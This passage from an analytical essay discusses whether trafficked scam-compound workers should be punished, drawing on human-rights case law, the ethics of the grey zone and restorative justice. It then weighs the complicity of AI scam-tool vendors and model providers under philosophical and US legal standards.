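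Fitzgerald's invented examples show where the choice of test matters. Jane accepts an office job and ends up locked in a compound, where she sees managers beat other workers and sees people die trying to escape. Nobody hits her, but managers occasionally threaten her and her family. She easily meets the causation test but might not meet a narrow compulsion test, because she faced no specific threat. John knows from the start that the job is running scams. He expects good money but is beaten, confined and kept in filthy rooms. Fitzgerald thinks the principle should protect him as well, because he never agreed to those conditions.

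John is a harder case than she allows. She supports a "but for" version of causation, which asks whether the person would have committed the offence if they had not been trafficked. John had set out to defraud people, so he probably would have. The compulsion test may protect him better, at least for the messages he sent after he tried to stop and the managers forced him to continue. Causation is usually described as the broader test, but it can be narrower for a willing recruit who loses his freedom.

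A pure "but for" test is very generous to most other workers. A former operator would never have learned to run a romance scam if he had not been trafficked, yet few people would excuse him for running one from home years later. Courts therefore also ask how closely the offence is linked to the trafficking. In a case that Fitzgerald cites, a court in The Hague convicted a trafficked domestic servant of a baby's manslaughter, although she had acted on her traffickers' orders. The judges thought the killing was not connected closely enough with the work she had to do. Scamming is the work in a compound, so the fraud itself raises no such difficulty, but beating a colleague on a manager's orders or recruiting a replacement in order to leave might.

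ASEAN reports that UN experts prefer causation because it is broader and easier to prove, but its Guideline leaves the choice to each state. *From Punishment to Protection (of rights)* (Carty Cowling, 2026), a paper for an international network of anti-trafficking NGOs, overstates the Guideline's wording by saying that it recommends causation.

### V.C.L. and A.N. v. the United Kingdom

In May 2009, police with a drug warrant entered a four-bedroom house in Cambridge and found a 15-year-old Vietnamese boy alone with 420 cannabis plants. The boy, known in court as V.C.L., had a mobile phone with credit and £100 in cash. Two weeks earlier, officers answering a burglary call in London had found A.N., a 17-year-old also from Vietnam, hiding from intruders near another cannabis factory. He told them that the factory's windows were bricked up, its door was locked from the outside, and he worked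 without pay. After a few days outside, he had tried not to go back, but his boss told him he might be killed if he stopped working.

Both pleaded guilty on their lawyers' advice. A.N.'s lawyer thought a duress defence would fail because he could have run away during those days outside. The British authority responsible for identifying trafficking victims later concluded that traffickers had exploited both of them, and in V.C.L.'s case it did so before he was sentenced. Prosecutors disagreed and continued, pointing to the boys' phones and cash, gaps in their stories and A.N.'s chances to escape. When social services suggested that V.C.L. change his plea, his own barrister called this "outrageous". V.C.L. received 20 months' detention and A.N. 18. The English Court of Appeal shortened the sentences but upheld the convictions, reasoning that article 26 of the Council of Europe convention was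 about sentencing and did not limit the decision to prosecute.

Trajer (2021) notes that *V.C.L. and A.N. v. the United Kingdom* (2021) was the first judgment by an international court on whether a state can violate trafficked people's rights by prosecuting them. The European Court of Human Rights refused to create a general immunity. It observed that article 26, article 8 and a similar rule in a 2014 forced labour treaty all require compulsion, and that all three allow states not to prosecute but do not oblige them to hold back. The court found no absolute bar on prosecution, even for children.

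They did find that a prosecution can conflict with the state's duty to protect victims under article 4 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which bans slavery and forced labour. Once the authorities have a credible suspicion of trafficking, a trained person must assess the suspect promptly, and prosecutors should wait for the result as far as possible. Prosecutors may reject the assessment only for clear reasons consistent with the international definition of trafficking, and the British prosecutors had given none. Having a phone, some cash and weekly groceries did not show that V.C.L. was free, especially since official guidance already warned that traffickers were exploiting Vietnamese children in cannabis factories.

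The judges therefore found that the UK had violated article 4 and article 6, the right to a fair trial, in each boy's case. Without an assessment, the boys could not obtain evidence fundamental to their defence, and they had pleaded guilty without full knowledge of the facts. Each received €25,000 in damages. The judges described the violations as essentially procedural and did not decide whether the prosecutions were justified. The UK asked the Grand Chamber, the court's highest bench, to rehear the case, but it refused, according to HTMSE, a consultancy whose director represented V.C.L.

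For scam workers, the most useful part of the judgment is the duty to investigate before charging. Police in any European state that receives a returnee from a Myanmar compound know at least as much about trafficking into the compounds as British police knew about trafficking into cannabis factories in 2009, so a credible suspicion should exist from the start. The judgment would help adults less than children at the next stage, because adults must also show that someone used force, deception or another of the listed means. It does not bind the Asian and African countries that most of the workers come from.

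### Section 45 of the Modern Slavery Act

The section 45 defence was enacted in 2015, too late for V.C.L. and A.N. It combines the two tests and leads to a full acquittal. Adults must show that they acted under compulsion, that the compulsion came from slavery or trafficking-related exploitation, and that a reasonable person in their situation would have had no realistic alternative. The reasonable person is assumed to share the defendant's age, sex and any physical or mental illness or disability. People under 18 need only have acted as a direct consequence of their exploitation, and as a reasonable person in their situation would have.

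Unlike duress, the adult test does not require a threat of death or serious injury, and the harm need not be almost immediate. A jury could consider the locked gates, the debt and the evening beatings together when deciding whether the man in the simplified case had any realistic way out.

Schedule 4 of the Act excludes more than 100 offences from the defence, including murder, kidnapping, robbery, blackmail and trafficking itself. Fraud is not excluded, so an operator charged with it can raise the defence. But an operator whose managers order him to threaten targets with releasing intimate pictures would be committing blackmail and could not use it. Neither could a worker charged with trafficking the replacement he recruited in order to get out. Both would have to rely on duress or ask prosecutors to drop the case.

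Later rulings have been mixed for defendants. In *MK v R* (2018), which ASEAN cites as a model, the Court of Appeal held that the prosecution must disprove the defence, as it must with duress in England. In *R v Brecani* (2021), it held that juries should not hear the official decision that a defendant is a trafficking victim, because the caseworkers who make these decisions are not expert witnesses. In *R v AAD* (2022), it confirmed that a judge can still stop a prosecution when prosecutors have no rational basis for departing from such a decision. An official finding can therefore stop an operator's prosecution in England, but it cannot help him much before a jury.

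### The narrower American standard

The US government accepts the principle with a qualification. The State Department's 2023 version opposes "inappropriately" penalising victims of severe trafficking solely for acts that directly resulted from being trafficked. In 2022 Hilary Axam, who led the Justice Department's trafficking prosecution unit, explained how prosecutors decide what is appropriate. They compare the gravity of the victim's acts with the severity of the victimisation, the harm the victim caused with the harm the victim suffered, and the victim's punishment with the trafficker's. On this approach, heavy punishment for drug possession or prostitution would presumably be inappropriate, but serious harm to other people may require it.

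Wechsler thinks this leaves little of the principle, since heavy punishment for minor offences would seem wrong whether or not the defendant was a victim. She also objects that comparing sentences makes the victim's punishment depend on the trafficker's choices. If the trafficker accepts a plea deal, the victim may get a light sentence, but if he goes to trial and gets a long sentence, that could justify a longer one for the victim. Comparing harms would be a serious obstacle for a scam operator, because prosecutors could add up the losses of everyone he helped defraud.

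Nearly every US state has some law based on the principle. These laws provide immunity or a defence, send trafficked defendants to special courts or social services, or clear their criminal records afterwards. Wechsler mainly criticises legislators for narrowing them by excluding serious offences, setting age limits and requiring proof of a definite link between the crime and the trafficking. That link is hard to prove for someone who has no documents and whose traffickers are overseas. Federal law offers less. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed the Trafficking Survivors Relief Act, which would let survivors clear federal criminal records. But clearing a record helps survivors only after they have been arrested and convicted, which the principle is supposed to prevent.

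### What happens to people who leave the compounds

States often fall well short of the treaties. In January 2026, Cambodian police arrested several ringleaders, and thousands of workers walked out of compounds within days. *Pig‑Butchering Scams and the Non‑Punishment Principle* (Forsberg 2026) reports that some who returned home, for example to Indonesia, have faced fraud charges. Indonesia is one of the few countries in the region whose non-punishment rule covers any crime, so a gap in the list of offences cannot explain the charges there. But the rule requires coercion, so it helps only if investigators look for signs of coercion. In October 2025, South Korea flew 64 of its citizens home from Cambodia, and police took them into custody as suspects.

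The best figure dates from October 2022, when the Royal Thai Police said that 70 per cent of the trafficking victims who had returned from scam centres faced prosecution for money laundering, fraud or organised crime. Fitzgerald adds that the police charged some returnees as scammers after a Thai agency had identified them as victims and cleared them to go home. She partly blames police performance measures, since officers judged on arrests and charges gain nothing by letting a suspect go. Public anger over scam losses adds to the pressure to prosecute.

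People can be punished, in the broad sense of the principle, without being prosecuted. Carty Cowling describes Huong, a Vietnamese graduate whom traffickers took into a Cambodian scam centre while she was working as a translator. A senior minister personally ordered her release, but she then spent almost three months in immigration detention, metres from gangsters awaiting deportation for trafficking women like her. Guards demanded a bribe each time before giving her the food and water she had ordered. Vietnamese border guards and police in her home town later extorted more money from her for overstaying in Cambodia.

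### Free participants who pose as victims

Willing recruits are more likely to claim coercion if the rule is more generous than duress. Forsberg adds that false claims could weaken confidence in the protections for people who really were trafficked. Such claims would be easy to make, because a man who worked in a compound for the money has seen the batons and locked gates and can describe them as well as someone who was forced to work there.

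ASEAN answers that criminals can misuse any law, and that wrongly punishing victims is a greater risk in practice than wrongly protecting offenders. To limit misuse, it recommends that officials check each element of the trafficking definition and then the link to the offence, and investigate more thoroughly when the offence is more serious. Scam cases may suit this approach better than most, because police could use software logs of shifts, chats and results, if they can obtain them, to see who earned bonuses and who missed quotas. ASEAN's claim about which error is more common depends on how many of the people leaving the compounds were held there.

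Wechsler would accept more false claims of trafficking. She argues that police and prosecutors already look for an ideal victim who is weak, blameless and cooperative, and so overlook people like Yvette, who was both a victim and an offender. Requiring stricter proof would exclude more of them. She wants any reasonable sign of trafficking to be enough to move a defendant from the criminal courts to restorative justice, in which the person who did the harm works with those who suffered it to repair it. Someone who took part freely and lied to enter that process would avoid prison, but he would still have to answer to the people he had defrauded.

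## The view that coerced operators keep part of the responsibility

Wechsler's proposal assumes that a trafficked person can be a victim and still bear some responsibility. The duress defence and the non-punishment principle make little allowance for this, because a court either convicts or acquits, and the principle either covers a worker or doesn't. Several philosophers and scholars of mass violence think that a person can both suffer a wrong and commit one, and that both come in degrees. On this view, the syndicate bears most of the responsibility for the woman's loss of $40,000 in the simplified case, but the man who wrote to her may still be partly responsible, even if nobody should punish him.

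### The grey zone

Primo Levi, an Italian chemist who survived Auschwitz, introduced the term "grey zone" in *The Drowned and the Saved* (1986) for the space between victims and persecutors in the Nazi camps. Craps explains in *Grey Zone* that Levi understood the wish to divide people into "us" and "them" but thought this division was inadequate for describing life in the camps, where the Nazis tried to turn victims into accomplices. Some prisoners kept order in return for a little more food. The SS forced others, the Sonderkommando, to run the crematoria.

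Levi did not think this made everyone equally guilty, and he insisted that nobody should confuse the murderers with their victims. He thought a prisoner's guilt depended on how much they had contributed and how strongly the Nazis had coerced them. He would readily have absolved those who contributed least under the greatest coercion. Others might be seriously guilty, but he knew of no human court fit to judge them. In *Primo Levi's Last Will and Testament*, the critic Clive James notes that Levi had no harsh words even for the Sonderkommando survivors. James adds that prisoners who did reprehensible things could reasonably say they would never have considered them in normal life. A trafficked operator can say that too, although a scam compound is not a death camp and his targets are not his fellow prisoners.

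The American philosopher Claudia Card extended Levi's idea beyond the camps. In *Women, Evil, and Grey Zones* (2000), she argues that grey zones develop wherever oppression is severe and lasting, and that the people in them are victims who become complicit in doing to others the evils that threaten them. She thinks they can sometimes resist, but that outsiders can rarely judge when. Her definition almost exactly fits a worker who recruits his own replacement, but it fits an ordinary operator only loosely, because his managers threaten him with beatings and the harm he helps do to others is theft.

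In *Responsibility and Responsiveness*, Govier and Verwoerd (2011) discuss political conflicts such as those in South Africa and Northern Ireland. They hold that the roles of victim and perpetrator are quite distinct within a single act, and that it is a mistake to apply either label to the whole conflict or the rest of someone's life. On this view, the man in the simplified case wronged the woman and his managers wronged him, and neither wrong cancels the other. Govier and Verwoerd make an exception for extreme coercion, such as when militias abducted and drugged small children and sent them to commit atrocities, so some operators may bear no blame at all.

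Their examples of extreme coercion include the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a Ugandan rebel group that abducted children and made them fight. Dominic Ongwen was one of those children and later became an LRA commander. In *Complex political perpetrators* (2009), Erin Baines uses his life to describe young people on the extreme margins of society who use violence as a form of political agency. She thinks that ignoring them in debates about justice after atrocities risks prolonging the violence. Ongwen's case shows how a court treated someone who was both victim and perpetrator, although scam operators are not rebels.

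### Dominic Ongwen at the International Criminal Court

LRA fighters abducted Ongwen in 1987, when he was about nine. The charges covered July 2002 to December 2005, when he was an adult commanding first a battalion and then a brigade. In February 2021 the court convicted him of 61 war crimes and crimes against humanity, including murder, torture, sexual slavery and conscripting children under 15. Many of the crimes took place during attacks on four camps for displaced people.

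Dominic Ongwen's lawyers pleaded mental disease and duress, arguing that his abduction and years of indoctrination had a lasting effect on his mind and his freedom to choose. The judges found that when he committed the crimes, he had no mental disease and faced no threat of imminent death or of imminent or continuing serious harm. The Elephant (2021) quotes their finding that he had a realistic chance of leaving and did not take it. According to Human Rights Watch (2021), they also noted that he contested orders from the LRA's leader, Joseph Kony, when he disagreed with them, and abused his so-called wives in private, when nobody was there to force him.

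The judges said his crimes would have justified life imprisonment if not for his abduction and early years in the LRA, and they sentenced him to 25 years. JURIST's *ICC sentences former rebel commander to 25 years in prison* (2021) quotes their description of a man who "willfully and lucidly" caused tremendous suffering after enduring extreme suffering himself. *ICC Sentences LRA Leader to 25 Years* reports that one judge wanted 30 years. The court also refused a defence request to replace prison with traditional Ugandan reconciliation, partly because its statute gave it no power to do so.

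In December 2022 the appeal judges unanimously upheld the convictions and, by a majority, the sentence. They agreed that being a victim of crime does not by itself justify committing one, but said that past experiences which fall short of a defence can still count at sentencing. Part of their reasoning would help compound workers, because they held that the threat must be present and real when the accused acts, but the harm could follow at once or later. A worker threatened in the afternoon with a beating that evening could therefore argue that he is already under a present threat.

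One critic, writing in The Conversation, objects that the court separated the abducted child too sharply from the adult commander, who had learned his ideas of fairness and mercy inside the LRA. The objection is reasonable, but compound workers rarely need to rely on it, because most arrive as adults with ordinary moral ideas and the syndicate threatens them during the fraud itself. Ongwen's case is still relevant to them because of how criminal courts handle degrees of responsibility. His history greatly affected his sentence but not the verdict, so a court that took the same approach could recognise an operator's partial responsibility only after a conviction.

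### What an unpunished operator may still owe

If punishment is wrong, an operator may still owe acknowledgement, evidence or help with repair, and the case for each is different.

Acknowledgement means that the operator tells the target what happened and admits his own part in it. If he is excused but not justified, he has still wronged her, and his admission confirms what she may doubt, that she lost her money to a practised deception and not through her own stupidity. Govier and Verwoerd think an apology from the person who did the harm has a special meaning for those who suffered it. The man in the simplified case is also the only person who can tell the woman which parts of their three weeks of conversation came from him and which came from a script or the software.

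The duty to give evidence does not depend on blame. A former operator may know managers' names, account details and the location of a building, and he has a reason to share them, just as a passer-by with a rope has a reason to throw it to someone drowning. The records that Koorimannil smuggled out of Tai Chang show how valuable such evidence can be. The duty is weaker if speaking would endanger his family, and many workers have nothing to hand over. Ivan Franceschini and Li, who have talked to about 100 survivors, quote one in *Scam Factories* whose managers wiped his phone before giving it back. The duty is also compatible with ASEAN's rule that protection must not depend on cooperation, since a state can hope for evidence without requiring it in exchange for protection.

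Repair is the hardest of these to justify. The syndicate planned the theft and has the money, so it owes the woman $40,000. It would be perverse to demand the money from a man who was deprived of his liberty to make the theft possible. If he received nothing from the theft, he has nothing to return to her.

Govier and Verwoerd nevertheless separate responsibility for doing something from responsibility for responding to it, which they call "response-ability". David Kaczynski had no part in the bombings by his brother Ted, the Unabomber, but he apologised to the survivors and tried to build relationships with them. Govier and Verwoerd regard such responses as usually optional, though they suggest that people who did the harm themselves may be in a special position. A trafficked operator is closer to the harm than David was, because he wrote the messages. He can therefore owe the woman honesty,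 if she wants it, and perhaps some effort to warn others or help trace her money, without owing her the money itself.

Even wrongdoers who want to make amends can find it difficult. Brian Mitchell, a South African police commander, ordered an attack that killed 11 people in 1988. At his amnesty hearing before the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, he promised to help rebuild the community he had attacked, and a local leader whose mother had died in the massacre forgave him. Five years later he had achieved little, because he had trouble finding work and lacked money. A former operator who comes home in debt will have even less to make amends with.

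### Restorative justice

Restorative justice is a way to ask for these things without a conviction. A trained facilitator usually prepares each side separately. Then the person who did the harm, the person who suffered it and their supporters meet and agree on what would help repair it. Wechsler thinks this suits trafficked offenders because it examines the harm done to them as well as the harm they did. The jurors who convicted Yvette never heard that her trafficker had abused her.

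Wechsler also argues that prison demands too little. She draws on Danielle Sered, who runs a restorative justice programme in New York. In Sered's words, "All one has to do to be punished is not to escape." Sered lists five elements of accountability: admitting responsibility, acknowledging the effect on others, showing genuine remorse, repairing the harm as far as possible, and not doing it again. Prison can achieve only the last, and perhaps only while the person is inside.

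Whether this satisfies the non-punishment principle depends on what counts as punishment. The philosopher R. A. Duff considers restorative justice a form of punishment because it is painful and burdensome, and people undergo it because they committed an offence. Wechsler replies that punishment is meant to cause suffering, whereas any pain in a restorative meeting is a side effect that the others present help the person to bear. Her reply is less convincing when the alternative is prosecution. Many programmes send people back to court if they do not do what they agreed to, and Wechsler admits that her proposal would have the same problem. A worker who apologises to avoid a fraud trial is not apologising freely, and the target has reason to doubt his sincerity.

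Scam cases add difficulties that she does not discuss. Koorimannil could not meet everyone he wrote to, and he may not know which of them lost money. Programmes sometimes let a surrogate stand in for the person harmed, and a few defrauded people could perhaps speak for many. But a target who fell in love with Ella may find it unbearable to meet Koorimannil, who wrote her messages, or may still be attached to him. Loyola Law School's *Restorative Justice*, which presents a proposed Californian pilot for trafficking cases, treats survivors' safety and choice as central concerns for similar reasons.

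The evidence from victims of other crimes is moderately encouraging. Batchelor (2022) cites a review that identified 35 studies documenting psychological change after restorative justice, including closure and a different view of the offender. It also cites research in which some victims had fewer symptoms of trauma. The number of studies does not show how often these changes happen, and people who agree to meet an offender may differ from those who refuse. For most operators and targets, a written account sent through an intermediary is probably more realistic than a meeting.

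### Commission, recruitment and promotion

Suppose the syndicate gives the man in the simplified case 5 per cent of what he brings in, so he receives $2,000 of the woman's money. Accepting a payment he cannot safely refuse adds little to his blame, but the money is still hers, and he should return whatever he has left when he gets out. His blame grows if he meets his quota and keeps working for more commission, because the threat no longer explains the extra messages. Even then, managers may raise the quota of anyone who exceeds it or punish a worker who stops early.

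Recruiting is worse because it puts another person in the position the recruiter wants to leave. Yvette did something close to this when she gave advice on looking happy with clients to the girl her trafficker was also selling. End Slavery Tennessee's *When Victims Offend* describes a council that spent three years researching and debating cases of trafficking victims who commit crimes, including trafficking. Its members did not always agree. A worker who lures a friend into a compound under threat of death may still have an excuse. But he knows from experience what awaits the friend, and it would be very hard to defend the claim that he owes the friend nothing because he was a victim himself.

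Promotion is weaker evidence of freedom than the judges suggested when they discussed Ongwen's rise through the ranks. In a compound, becoming a team leader may be a worker's only way to stop being beaten. How he uses his new discretion is better evidence. Ongwen's private crimes were strong evidence against him because no order explained them, and similar reasoning applies to a team leader who beats workers when no manager is watching. A leader who hides his team's poor results from the managers is using the same discretion to protect his workers. *Zero-Sum Failure* (2025), a critique of the Ongwen judgment, proposes treating sexual violence by victim-perpetrators separately from their other conflict-related crimes. The same approach would let an investigator excuse a team leader's fraud and still hold him responsible for rape.

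### Whether partial blame is a second injury

Levi thought that in creating the Sonderkommando the Nazis had tried to shift the burden of guilt onto their victims, leaving them without even the comfort of innocence. Card later called it "diabolical" to deliberately put people where they must risk their own moral ruin to survive. A syndicate that forces a man to deceive lonely strangers does something similar to him, whatever its motive. Telling him afterwards that he shares the blame may complete the harm. Wechsler similarly worries that survivors who take part in restorative justice will accept more responsibility than they deserve, and she wants facilitators who understand how traffickers control people.

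But treating an operator as a mere instrument of the syndicate also has a drawback. If nothing he did in the compound was his own act, he deserves no credit for warning a target or for writing so clumsily that she lost interest, and his remorse is only a symptom. Card observed that people who lived through such extremes often went on using moral categories and holding one another responsible.

Both concerns have force, and much depends on who is blaming the operator. An operator who decides that he owes a target an apology is exercising agency the syndicate tried to take from him. A prosecutor who has never faced a beating and demands that apology is in the position Card warned outsiders about. This is a reason to let operators offer repair rather than order them to make it, at least when they did only what the threats required. It also means that often nobody can enforce the responsibility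 they keep.

### Whom people believe

The Norwegian criminologist Nils Christie explained in *The Ideal Victim* (1986) why people find it hard to see someone as both a victim and a perpetrator. The person who most easily gets full recognition as a victim, whom he calls the ideal victim, is weak and is attacked by a big, bad stranger while doing something respectable in a place where nobody could blame her for being. Sarah Jankowitz argues in *Intergroup struggles over victimhood in violent conflict* that groups in conflict use this image to present themselves as blameless, which makes victims and perpetrators look like separate kinds of people even when the violence was more complicated.

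Compound workers fit the image of a victim poorly, since they are often healthy young men who went abroad for money and then helped to rob people. Franceschini and Li describe a survivor whose claim police rejected because a photograph on his phone showed him laughing with colleagues. Officials may also have reasons not to believe such workers. The Diplomat's *Debating Victimhood* reports that Cambodia's anti-trafficking committee has called over 90 per cent of forced-scamming claims false, and attributes this to the ruling elite's heavy involvement in the industry. China took back at least 60,000 people from the region's compounds but openly and formally classified only a few of them as victims.

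The image hurts both workers who committed fraud and those who committed little or none. Alice, a Taiwanese woman whom Franceschini and Li interviewed, was repeatedly raped in scam compounds. When she got home, one of her best friends called her stupid for wanting a well-paid job.

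## The view that suppliers of AI tools share the guilt

On this view, companies that sell AI tools used in fraud are accomplices, who share the guilt because they help others commit the fraud. A coerced operator can plead that his managers would have beaten him, but nobody threatens these companies, and they make money from the software. The charge is far stronger against a vendor that builds a program for scammers than against a company whose model translated one friendly remark into Turkish.

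### What makes a supplier complicit

*On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) defines complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. The contribution must causally affect the wrong, or at least be capable of doing so. People who commit a wrong together each bear full responsibility for it, which goes beyond complicity. Pardoning a wrong that is already over falls short of complicity because the pardon contributes nothing to it. The degree of complicity depends on how close the contribution was to the wrong, how easily the contributor could have reversed it, and how often they made it.

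Lepora and Goodin also have a formula for blame, which *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a set of reading notes on their work, gives as:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Badness is how serious the main wrong is. Responsibility depends on whether the accomplice acted voluntarily, knew that they were contributing, and knew that what they were contributing to was wrong. Nobody can measure these quantities, so only the formula's structure matters. If responsibility is zero, so is blame, which is why a bank teller who hands over money at gunpoint is complicit but not blameworthy. A supplier that would rather the fraud didn't happen can still deserve blame, because the first half of the formula doesn't depend on sharing the syndicate's purpose. A supplier that doesn't know what its customers are doing deserves no blame, however much it helps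 them.

Some tools also contribute to worse wrongs than others. A translation program helps scammers take a woman's savings, while CloudSeven, which monitors the workers, may help a syndicate hold people in forced labour. If CloudSeven's makers knew who was using it, they are more to blame than the makers of a translation program would be.

The American philosopher Christopher Kutz holds that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it, "independently of the actual difference I make", as quoted in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*. His example is the Allied bombing of Dresden. One airman's bombs may have hardly changed the death toll, but he has a connection to the firestorm that someone at home in Iowa lacks. An engineer who joined a vendor in order to serve scammers would therefore be accountable for the frauds even if customers never used his feature.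 But a company that sells to everybody, and does not mean to be part of any fraud, falls outside Kutz's principle even if it knows that some customers are criminals. Lepora and Goodin's account covers more suppliers, and most of the dispute about AI companies concerns suppliers that only their account covers.

### Whether "someone else would have supplied it" is an excuse

Suppliers can argue that refusing to sell would change little, and in the market for scam software that is probably true. A CloudSeven customer who loses access to one AI model can switch to another. When 007TG, the vendor behind CloudSeven, shut down, web pages advertising its products sent visitors to a different program.

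In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), the legal philosopher John Gardner examines arms dealers' excuse that competitors would have made the sales anyway. He argues that accomplices always make a causal difference, through the person who commits the main wrong. A dealer has to justify his own sales, and he can cite the sales his competitors would have made only if he sold in order to prevent them. Arms dealers sell for money, so the excuse fails, and it fails for a vendor on Telegram for the same reason. A model provider could honestly make the argument if it left a scam account open for a week so that police could trace the managers, because it would be acting to prevent a greater harm.

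Lepora and Goodin are slightly more lenient because they consider how essential a contribution was. On their view, a supplier the syndicate could easily replace is less complicit than one it could not do without. That seems right, but being replaceable only reduces a supplier's blame. Replaceability matters more to the separate question of prevention, since one company's withdrawal may protect nobody.

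Gardner adds that help must affect the crime to count as assistance, and that an offer of help with no effect is only a failed attempt to assist. CloudSeven's code lists many models that the program may never have used, so some of their developers may have contributed nothing to any scam.

### The tool vendors

The public case against the vendors comes mainly from C4ADS and is circumstantial. Di Girolamo writes that developers "may be designing these tools to deliberately target scammers" and calls criminal misuse likely. C4ADS also states that naming a company does not imply that the company broke any law.

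007TG ran at least 13 Telegram channels, and the contact page for each of its tools led to Telegram. Criminal groups favour Telegram for advertising services, though many lawful businesses use it too. Customers paid through accounts on BitSky, an affiliated social network for cryptocurrency users. KT took payment in Tron, a cryptocurrency platform that carried more than half of the world's illegal crypto activity in 2024. That figure does not show what share of Tron's users are criminals, so using Tron is weak evidence of a vendor's guilt on its own.

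007TG's ownership is more suspicious. No company of that name is registered in the countries where it appeared to operate. Di Girolamo concludes that it was likely the same company as HiSeven, a marketing firm registered in Singapore, because the same registrants held the domains of both. HiSeven does not appear to have disclosed the connection. In July 2025 a page on one of HiSeven's subdomains advertised the 007TG tools. By October the page required a login and was labelled as a property developer's site.

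KT is even harder to trace. Its advertising names a Singaporean operator that does not appear in Singapore's company register. It sells through at least six near-identical websites, whose testimonials use headshots taken from LinkedIn under other names. The program's properties list the lead developer of a free build tool as the copyright holder, apparently because KT's programmers left the default text in place, which Di Girolamo says may have been an oversight.

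Both vendors offered functions that an honest exporter would seldom need. Besides tools for getting round bans, the 007TG suite included one that generated phone numbers for more than 200 jurisdictions, one that issued virtual payment cards in batches, and one that, according to its English page, simulated device fingerprints so that platforms could not detect multiple accounts. Some ordinary marketers want these tools too, usually to send spam. The languages KT chose may be more revealing. Its menus come in Burmese, Nepali, Amharic, Oromo and Mizo, a language of north-east India, while its chatbots answer in Chinese by default. A Chinese firm with local staff in Ethiopia might want that combination, but so would a compound with Chinese managers and workers from a dozen poor countries.

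When 007TG and HiSeven closed in December 2025, 007TG announced that hackers had broken into its servers and that it could not recover. The true cause is uncertain. Trading nearly stopped that month in the public groups of Tudou Guarantee, a Telegram marketplace closely associated with scammers, but Di Girolamo found no direct link between the two events. 007TG's old advertisements led to Haiwang SCRM, a program whose website Chinese authorities had seized for criminal activity. Logs published by the authorities show Haiwang's operators inside the administration page of SCRM Champion, which they had probably tried to knock offline, so they look at least as much like its attackers as its partners.

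Together, these facts make it probable that both vendors knew who many of their customers were. Both contributed directly and repeatedly to the fraud, and 007TG sold tools for defeating the protections that might have stopped the messages. If the vendors did know, they are seriously blameworthy on Lepora and Goodin's account. If they designed the products for compounds, they are close to being partners in the fraud, and Kutz's principle also applies.

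### The companies and engineers behind the vendors

HiSeven's respectable image gave 007TG access to reputable partners. Alibaba Cloud, part of the Chinese technology group, signed a memorandum of understanding with HiSeven in Kuala Lumpur in 2024 and provided it with AI-driven cloud services. Alibaba Cloud's online marketplace listed both SCRM Champion and CloudSeven. On CloudSeven's website, the vendor also claimed to work with Tencent Cloud, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Huawei Cloud, but this may mean only that its program ran on their servers.

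None of this shows that Alibaba Cloud knew about scams. HiSeven presented itself as a marketing company and may have deceived its partners as well as the public. Still, a signed partnership gives a company more reason and opportunity to ask questions than an anonymous account does, and Di Girolamo made the connection with 007TG partly from domain registration records. On this evidence, a partner that failed to check was at most careless. Lepora and Goodin's responsibility factor depends on what the accomplice knew, so carelessness brings little blame under it.

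Freelance engineers knew even less, as far as anyone can tell. The anonymous 2024 advertisement for building SCRM Champion, posted on a freelancing site, also asked for automatic translation, a log of new contacts, and a check on whether a colleague had already spoken to the same person. Any sales department might ask for these. An engineer who built them from that list would be a cause of later frauds but innocent of them. He would no longer be innocent if the client explained over the following months what a "lead" was and he kept working. The developer whose name ended up in KT's copyright notice is the clearest case of innocence, since he appears only to have published a free tool that anyone can use.

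### The model providers

OpenAI and Google contributed something important, because fluent text in any language is the core of these products. The evidence for which models the products use is uneven. SCRM Champion publicly lists the OpenAI interface it uses. When Di Girolamo asked KT's role-play chatbot which model it ran on, it answered GPT-4, but chatbots can be wrong about this. The answer is more credible because OpenAI banned three accounts after seeing information from the Associated Press, and said they had been using its models to support online scams.

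Like a bank or a telephone company, a provider usually knows only that some customers commit fraud, and it forbids this in its terms. How much more it could find out is a separate and partly technical question. On the public evidence, neither company shared the syndicates' purpose or knowingly let a particular fraud continue. They would deserve more than slight blame only if they had ignored specific warnings, or if general knowledge were enough to make a seller an accomplice.

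### The law on helping by supplying

American judges have mostly refused to treat general knowledge of misuse as enough for liability. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed by an ISIS gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. The companies knew that ISIS supporters were using their services and had failed to remove many of them. The statute covered anyone who aids terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance", which the Supreme Court unanimously read to require conscious, voluntary and culpable participation in the wrong. Platforms that gave ISIS no special treatment did not meet that standard, just as a person who delivers mail that happens to help criminals would not.

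In 2021 Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers, accusing them of helping rogue dealers arm its drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun companies from most such claims, so Mexico had to show that the manufacturers had aided and abetted illegal sales. In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) the Supreme Court held, again unanimously, that an accomplice must take an active step to help the crime and must intend it to succeed. An ordinary merchant is not liable just for knowing that some buyers will misuse the goods. Mexico had not identified the rogue dealers, and the manufacturers sold to distributors rather than directly to dealers.

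The opinion contrasts this with the case of Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy that the justices concluded in 1943 had joined in a small-town doctor's illegal trade. The company sold him 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, when a typical physician used about 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. It offered him discounts, pressed him to buy more and carried on after law enforcement had warned it. A vendor that builds features to a syndicate's order, or helps its workers with their scripts, would look much like Direct Sales. A model provider looks more like the gun manufacturers, except that it can cut off a vendor at any moment, while a manufacturer cannot take back a pistol it has sold.

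That difference did not help the record companies in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox, an internet provider, received 163,148 notices in about two years that its customers' connections were being used for music piracy. Sony pointed out that Cox had cut off 32 subscribers for piracy and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that Cox was not liable, and seven held that a service provider is liable for its customers' copyright infringement only if it intended that infringement. To show intent, the copyright owner must prove either that the provider encouraged infringement or that its service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and failing to stop it is not enough. Ochoa (2026) writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright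 Law* that the ruling seems to reject a test based on knowledge and material contribution that appeal courts had used for over 50 years.

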